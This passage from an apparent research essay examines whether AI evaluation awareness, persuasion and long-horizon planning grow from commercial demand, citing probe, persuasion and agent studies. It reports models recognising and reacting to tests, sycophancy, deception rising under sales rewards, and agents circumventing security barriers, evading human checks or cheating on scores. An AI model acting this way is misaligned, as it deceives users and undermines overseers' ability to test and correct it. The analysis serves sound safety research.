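Researchers can look for test recognition in a model's activations as well as in its answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes text. To build a *linear probe*, a researcher averages the activations for prompts that suggest a test, does the same for prompts that suggest real use, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. The researcher then scores new prompts by how far their activations lie along that direction and checks whether test prompts and real prompts score differently.

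Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues developed this approach to test recognition in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), using a model with 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues then applied it to 15 models from four families in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that the signal followed a *power law*:

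*d* = *aN*ᵇ

Here *d* is the distance between the best probe's AUROC and 0.5, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and *b* are constants. Under this law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies *d* by the same factor. Chaudhary and colleagues presented the law as a way to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but they reported no value for *b*, which is needed to calculate a forecast.

The law cannot hold at every size, because *d* can never exceed 0.5. If *d* doubled with each tenfold increase in size, it would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to an impossible 0.8. Picking the best layer also slightly favours large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck.

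Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen 2.5 models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected these models had been trained on test data. Manek (2026) included them in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC of the best probe | Correct answers when asked |
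|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Size had no steady effect in the Qwen family, and in Gemma 2 the ability fell as the models grew. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of a question, none could reproduce much of the rest, and all of them predicted the questions less well than similar ones used for comparison. Simple memorisation therefore does not explain the Qwen results. The original trend is not a general law, though it may still hold for the models in the earlier study, since Manek tested different generations of Gemma and Llama.

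Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify transcripts and found that AUROC rose weakly with size, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase. The best model reached 0.714. *Instruction tuning*, the post-training that teaches a base model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. A model would have to become more than 200 times larger to gain 0.17 from size alone. These gains agree with the gap between base and chat models on the Situational Awareness Dataset and suggest that assistant training matters more than size, at least among models of up to 32 billion parameters.

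### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Many benchmark questions have a distinctive form, such as four options labelled A to D. A probe meant to identify tests might therefore detect only this form. Devbunova tested this by rewriting real users' questions as benchmark questions. A standard probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten questions as tests. It also missed every test item that looked like conversation.

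When Devbunova built a probe from examples in which form and purpose varied separately, false alarms fell to 7.2 per cent and the probe caught all the conversational test items. This suggests that the model represents something beyond layout. However, those items all came from one collection of dialogues, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify each of Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, and one Gemma model scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Much of what looks like test recognition in small open models is therefore sensitivity to format. This sensitivity can still spoil a benchmark, but evaluators can remove a format cue much more easily than hide a test's purpose.

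Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of test awareness across the models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. General benchmarks, by contrast, correlate so strongly that one factor accounts for most of the variation. A developer's overall progress is therefore a poor guide to any particular measure of test awareness, at least in this range of models.

### Where the ability comes from

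Text about AI is one possible source of situational awareness. Pretraining data includes papers on benchmarks, news about AI companies and discussions of how developers test models, and Carlsmith thought that training on internet text was a poor way to keep a model ignorant of such things. If this text matters, base models should already have some situational awareness, and models trained on more of this text should have more.

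Base models seem to have some situational awareness. Heidari and colleagues studied the Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes copies saved at each stage of training. Probes could partly separate test prompts from real ones in the base models, and separated them better after supervised fine-tuning.

Adding text to training data has had mixed effects. *Exploring Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) Fine-Tuning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning five models on 417 invented documents about how tests differ from real use, with no labelled examples. None of the models became significantly better at classifying prompts. GPT-4o improved at changing its behaviour according to the type of prompt, and a Llama model improved on one of the two tasks that measured this. Training on the research papers that introduced the benchmarks had no effect or made results slightly worse. Those papers were probably already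 in the models' training data, so the experiment shows little about what would happen if a developer removed them.

Situational awareness may also come from reinforcement learning in artificial environments, where the scored tasks resemble tests. A model that considers how the scoring works may earn more reward, even if nobody wants it to think that way.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a stage of its o3 model's training that came before any safety training. The company was using reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, and none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Yet when the model was given alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned being in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The model also reasoned more often about "hidden tests" of its code and about what would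 earn a reward. The increase also appeared where the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain it.

Some of the reasoning involved in test awareness is close to what coding customers want. A good programmer thinks about the checks a program will have to pass, including ones nobody has mentioned. Training that rewards a model for writing programs that pass checks could easily encourage it to think the same way about the tests it may face itself. Test awareness would then be a by-product of training for a skill that customers pay for.

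Safety training can have a similar effect, because it also uses invented scenarios. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked with OpenAI on o3 reported that some of their alignment training had at least doubled the model's test awareness. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 reported that mentions of testing rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

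Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) separated the training stages more finely in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They sent 444 harmful requests to saved copies of the model, collected eight answers to each request, and used another model to look for mentions of testing in the reasoning.

| Stage of training | Effect on mentions of testing | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
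| Pretraining | About 1.2% of coherent reasoning by the end | Little tendency to raise the subject |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Large increase | 21% of the example answers, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, mentioned testing |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Sharp fall | Only 8% of the better answers mentioned testing |
| Reinforcement learning | Increase of about half, on average | Unknown, because the developer has not published the model's attempts |

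Olmo probably copied the habit from DeepSeek-R1 during fine-tuning, which is another source that has little to do with the model's own reasoning. Copying cannot explain the later increase, because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts. The fall in the third stage may depend on the prompts, since Heidari and colleagues used questions from an honesty benchmark and found no such fall in the larger of two Olmo models.

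Heidari and colleagues also found that the probe's direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more likely to mention testing without much changing how it represents the difference internally. Cheng and colleagues similarly concluded from experiments with mathematics that this kind of training mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use.

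The remaining explanation is that models use general inference to recognise tests. A capable model may notice that a company's email system contains only three messages, one of which is incriminating. If so, more capable models should recognise more tests, but they should not recognise a test that contains no clues. Li and colleagues' comparison of newer and older models fits the first prediction, and AISI's re-enacted coding sessions fit the second. OpenAI's results also suggest this explanation, because o3 became more likely to mention alignment tests while taking them, but never did so in tests of its capabilities.

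Yet general reasoning ability cannot be the whole explanation. Nayan and colleagues found no reliable gain when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, and larger Gemma 2 models did worse than smaller ones in Manek's tests.

These causes probably work together. Training on text supplies facts about AI, assistant training teaches the model to apply them to itself, and reinforcement learning makes it reason about scoring more often. The model still needs clues in a particular test to recognise it. All three kinds of training serve products that customers buy, so situational awareness would probably have grown much as it did even if no customer had wanted it. Measuring each contribution would require training otherwise identical models with and without text about AI, and then with and without artificial environments.

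### What it would cost to reduce

Removing text about AI from pretraining data might reduce a model's general capabilities only modestly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keywords to find documents that discussed AI, and replaced the 9.3 per cent of pretraining data that matched. The resulting models did about as well on capability benchmarks as models trained on everything. But the study was about alignment and did not measure the models' ability to recognise tests. Standard benchmarks also include few questions about AI, and the many programmers who use assistants to build software on top of language models would notice the gap in knowledge.

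Researchers have also tried *steering*, which means adding a probe's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Nayan and colleagues used it to lower a Llama model's AUROC on transcripts by up to 0.123. But strong steering can damage other skills. In tests by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings.

Training a model to mention tests less often may be easy, as the third stage of Olmo's training suggests, but it could leave the model's ability to recognize tests intact. Removing that ability might conflict with customers' demand for models that know their own limits. Such a model has to know that it is an AI model, and from that it can easily infer that developers test models like it.

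Evaluators can instead leave the model unchanged and give it fewer clues that it is being tested. AISI's simulated coding tools sharply reduced the model's mentions of testing compared with the standard software, without weakening its skills. This works best for everyday tasks, because better tools will not make a scenario look ordinary if it offers the model the chance to do something that would be extraordinary in real use.

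## Persuasion and what users and advertisers reward

Advertisers, political campaigns and charities hired people to persuade others long before AI existed, whereas no customer asks for a model that can recognise tests. A model's influence over its users depends on three separate traits, and different people reward each one.

Persuasion is a capability that anyone with something to sell may pay for. *Sycophancy* is a propensity to flatter users and agree with them. Few users would say they want it, but they can unintentionally reward it by rating flattering answers highly or coming back more often. Another propensity is misleading people in order to win. Hardly anyone asks for this outright, but a company that rewards a model for each sale without checking how the model made it may be rewarding deception anyway.

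### What makes a model more persuasive

In 2024 it looked as if making models larger would not make them much more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on 10 American political issues, on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little to gain from being larger.

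Those participants read a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations instead, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The models ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

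| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (possibly chance) |
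| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | +2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | +0.43 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one. Personal information helped little, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes research on personalisation as conflicting. It also notes that most studies of AI persuasion have focused on public policy and Western participants.

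Models of the same size can differ widely in persuasiveness, and a small model can catch up with a large one, so persuasion is not mainly a by-product of scale. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference between them was as large as the trend predicts from about 160 times more training compute. With the reward model's help, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model that took roughly 50 times as much compute to train. A developer can therefore add persuasion separately from scale, as in Epoch's contingent world, or choose not to add it.

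Persuasion could still be a by-product of something other than scale. OpenAI has not said what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and there is no sign that it was aiming at political persuasion. The 3.50 points may have come from training the model to be a more helpful or likeable assistant. Training aimed at persuasion had its clearest effect on open models and added little to commercial ones.

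The models also seem to have persuaded people by producing relevant information quickly, an ordinary assistant skill that customers already pay for. Of the eight prompts tested, the instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, ahead of prompts based on storytelling or on appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

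Responses with more claims also contained more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and judged 81 per cent accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

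The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. At least in political argument, falsehood looks like a by-product of making many claims. A campaign that insisted on accuracy might lose little persuasiveness if the model could find enough true things to say.

### Against human experts

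*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
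|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They still lost, by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as a human, which cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54.

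The models' advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from speed and ready knowledge, which developers would want in an assistant even if nobody wanted it to be persuasive. So superhuman persuasion in text looks largely like a by-product, although the earlier experiments show that work aimed at persuasion can increase it further.

Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. Customers who don't notice false claims can hardly reject a model for making them.

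The effect extended to behaviour. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But information-heavy conversations are less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions, so a seller or a campaign may need a different approach.

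When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A buyer who wants lasting influence would probably have to pay for repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether their effects accumulate. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted.

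### Training a model to win

Buyers of persuasion usually care about a result, such as a sale or a vote. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directly on such results. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 imaginary people, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on them and chose one.

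El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages against the original product description, biography or article. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version was above 50 per cent.

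| Task and model | Gain (points) | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which El and Zou also counted as harms, increased for both models.

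The relative figures in the paper's abstract sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Qwen's false posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Llama's 14.0 per cent rise in misleading pitches was about three more in 1,024. In two of the abstract's three pairs of figures, the gain and the harm also come from different training runs. For example, the run that produced the 6.3 per cent gain in sales increased misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent, not 14.0. Some of the falsehoods were also minor. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

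The study's main weakness is its simulated audience. El and Zou checked the gain in sales with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. That test measured the descriptions' appeal and did not show that people reward deception. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with simple demographic profiles, misleading pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The simulated customers never received the product. A real customer could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere.

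El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. That possibility is less reassuring in politics, because voters have no product to return and participants in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice false claims.

In the cyber case, a company that buys a coding assistant gains nothing from the model's ability to attack hospitals, but a seller does gain when a false claim closes a sale. Rewarding a model for persuasion can therefore also reward deception, and removing the deception may reduce the seller's revenue. Developers sometimes accept such a loss. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the attempt, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

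### How users rewarded flattery

Users can reward a bad trait, such as sycophancy, even when no advertiser is involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

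*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that might weaken users' control over their own judgements or actions in ways they would later regret. These were uncommon, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains on such ratings will tend to get more of this behaviour. This may partly explain why more capable chat models were also more sycophantic in Ren and colleagues' tests.

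OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

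OpenAI had some warning, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In a trial, users preferred the new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, and it relied on the trial results.

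OpenAI reversed the decision within days, after users complained and posted examples of absurd praise, such as ChatGPT's reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Demand thus helped to correct a fault it had produced through ratings and return visits.

The correction was only partial, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because, at least in the short run, it could not remove the flattery by reverting to an earlier version without also losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The restored version was probably also the March 2025 GPT-4o that was so persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has shown that its flattery made it persuasive.

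Complaints also came from people annoyed by the flattery, a fault that customers could easily see and that OpenAI corrected in three days. Users who believed the flattery had less reason to object, and some of them talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

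Demand later favoured warmer models. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality. But it went ahead with plans to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although users who liked the model protested. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day by then, so OpenAI had little revenue to lose.

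### Companions, advertising and shopping

Companion apps sell the emotional attachment that other chatbots produce as a side effect. Some early users of Replika, which let people create AI friends, said they needed their companions to manage depression. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion companies settled five wrongful-death cases within 14 months and that Replika received a €5 million privacy fine. Character.AI, another companion company, is in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale of its business (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

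General assistants face similar claims. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the states allege the company harmed children and deceived adults in pursuit of profit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta over social media. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

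Advertising could become a much larger source of demand for persuasion. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that less than 200 days later, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Korean news report *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026) puts this at about 2.5 per cent of the company's revenue. The same report adds that OpenAI displays advertisements separately from ChatGPT's answers and says they do not influence those answers.

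If so, advertisers are paying for screen space and a model that infers what users want, rather than for a model that argues on the advertisers' behalf. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out users' intentions over several messages, runs an auction and places the winning advertisements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies have complained about performance. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring what advertisements achieve.

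An experiment with shoppers suggests how much more an advertiser could gain from a chatbot that argued for its products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
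|---|---|
| First in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues found that moving from search to chat made little difference to sales of sponsored books, but sales more than doubled when they told the chatbot to persuade shoppers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models all had similar effects with instructions and no extra training, so they already had the ability. An advertiser would need only the chatbot company's permission to use it, so demand affects whether companies use this ability more than whether their models have it.

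The models rarely made things up. The techniques most closely linked to success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss most of this persuasion.

A company that allowed such persuasion would risk losing some of its users' trust. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and when they learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuading chatbot but barely changed in the search group. Choosing one book is a small decision, though, and people may be harder to steer when they are spending a lot of money.

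Users also have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that one short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But people have to suspect a problem before they make such a request, and only 22 per cent of those who used Salvi and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

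## Long-horizon planning and the market for agents

Customers buy planning more directly than persuasion, which advertisers can get from models that nobody trained to persuade. They buy planning as *agents*, models that use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to work through a job without a person directing every step. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sell largely for the reason Carlsmith gave, that planning is useful.

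An agent that loses track of its goal after ten minutes can do only small jobs, so developers have good reason to build agents that can handle longer work. But customers may not want everything that comes with this ability, and their spending may not be the only thing that determines how far it grows.

### Measuring planning by the length of a task

METR measures this ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve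 is:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the time horizon. The constant *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. If *b* were 1, the model would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks up to a quarter as long as the horizon. A customer who needed that reliability from a model with a 27-hour horizon could then use it only for tasks of up to about 7 hours.

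The time horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long a model takes, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts work as one long task only if its parts are connected. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Task length is therefore a reasonable proxy for how much planning a task requires, although long tasks may also require more knowledge.

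*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed harder tasks to measure this because its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours. AISI's estimates for hacking also use time horizons.

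The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

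Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own work. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from ECI scores, so they are not METR's own measurements. Critics pointed out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible,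 which would lower the companies' figures. Even so, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so customers should not expect a 27-hour horizon to apply to ordinary work.

### Buying the ability to finish a job

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on work closer to what customers buy. It uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether the agent's results are at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

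A freelance project requires craft as well as planning, so part of this rise must come from skills other than planning. But the index is strong evidence of demand, because a client once paid for every project in it. Customers have been slower to hand over whole jobs than these scores might suggest. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites the organisation's polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

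Developers meet this demand partly by building or buying *RL environments*, simulated settings in which agents practise. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop, some tools, a task such as processing a refund, and a program that checks the result. Practising long tasks requires a lot of compute because the agent may take thousands of actions before it gets a single score, and that score gives little information about which actions helped.

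Such spending is the kind of evidence Epoch AI cited for the contingent world, though developers rarely publish the amounts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) mentions billions of dollars' worth of training data, but that includes more than environments.

AI capabilities also seem to improve faster in the areas where developers spend more. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, in which computers can check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. Models have no outside tools in that test, and recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that set-up.

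METR's November tests show a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If training on checkable tasks mainly improves planning on checkable tasks, it will increase some risks more than others. At least for now, commercial training probably improves an agent's ability to plan a network break-in more than its ability to plan how to gain political influence over several years. Breaking into a network gives quick and clear feedback at every step, much as programming does. A long political plan lacks that feedback and is hard to simulate in a training environment.

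### The useful amount and the excess

Planning is a bundle of abilities, and customers want most of them only up to a point.

| Part of planning | What a customer pays for | What would be too much |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a goal into steps | A sensible order of work without constant supervision | Steps that the customer would have refused to approve |
| Recovering from errors | Finding another way when something fails | Treating a security barrier as one more error to get round |
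| Persistence | Continuing until the job is done | Continuing after the budget runs out or somebody says stop |
| Gathering resources | Getting the files, computing time and money the job needs | Acquiring more than that, or keeping it afterwards |
| Coordinating with other agents | Dividing a large job among several agents | Helping other agents to avoid human checks |

Persistence in a model can be both useful to customers and dangerous. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models worked on AI research problems with a budget of 40 hours on a specialised chip. After 30 hours, 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts were still improving, compared with 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models often submitted a first workable answer and then only adjusted its settings. A customer with a hard problem would pay for a model that keeps making progress. But Breunig thought developers had advertised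 this same persistence before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

There is also some demand for agents that can gather resources, though it is smaller. Epoch AI describes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. An agent that runs a business has to earn money and spend it sensibly. A model that had escaped its developer's control would need to do the same to rent computers, which is why Shevlane and colleagues included earning money in their account of self-proliferation.

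Most of the excess in the table is in propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do. An agent that can work around a broken program can probably also work around an access control, and customers care whether it will. Developers can train or instruct it to stop at a spending limit, ask before buying anything and leave passwords alone, without making it a worse planner.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for submissions whose scores came from breaking the rules, and manually checked everything it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models. They attributed the low rate of cheating partly to careful instructions and task design, so models may cheat more when customers write hurried instructions.

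A developer can therefore sell an agent that plans well enough to be useful and oversteps less often. Removing the planning ability beyond what users need looks much harder. Anyone who gets past the safeguards, or retrains a downloadable model, can use the same planning skill for their own purposes.

Customers will press for restraint mainly where a lack of it harms them, as when an agent runs up a large bill or deletes its owner's files. The harm from self-proliferation or an attack on another company's computers would fall mostly on others.

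### Games that nobody pays models to play

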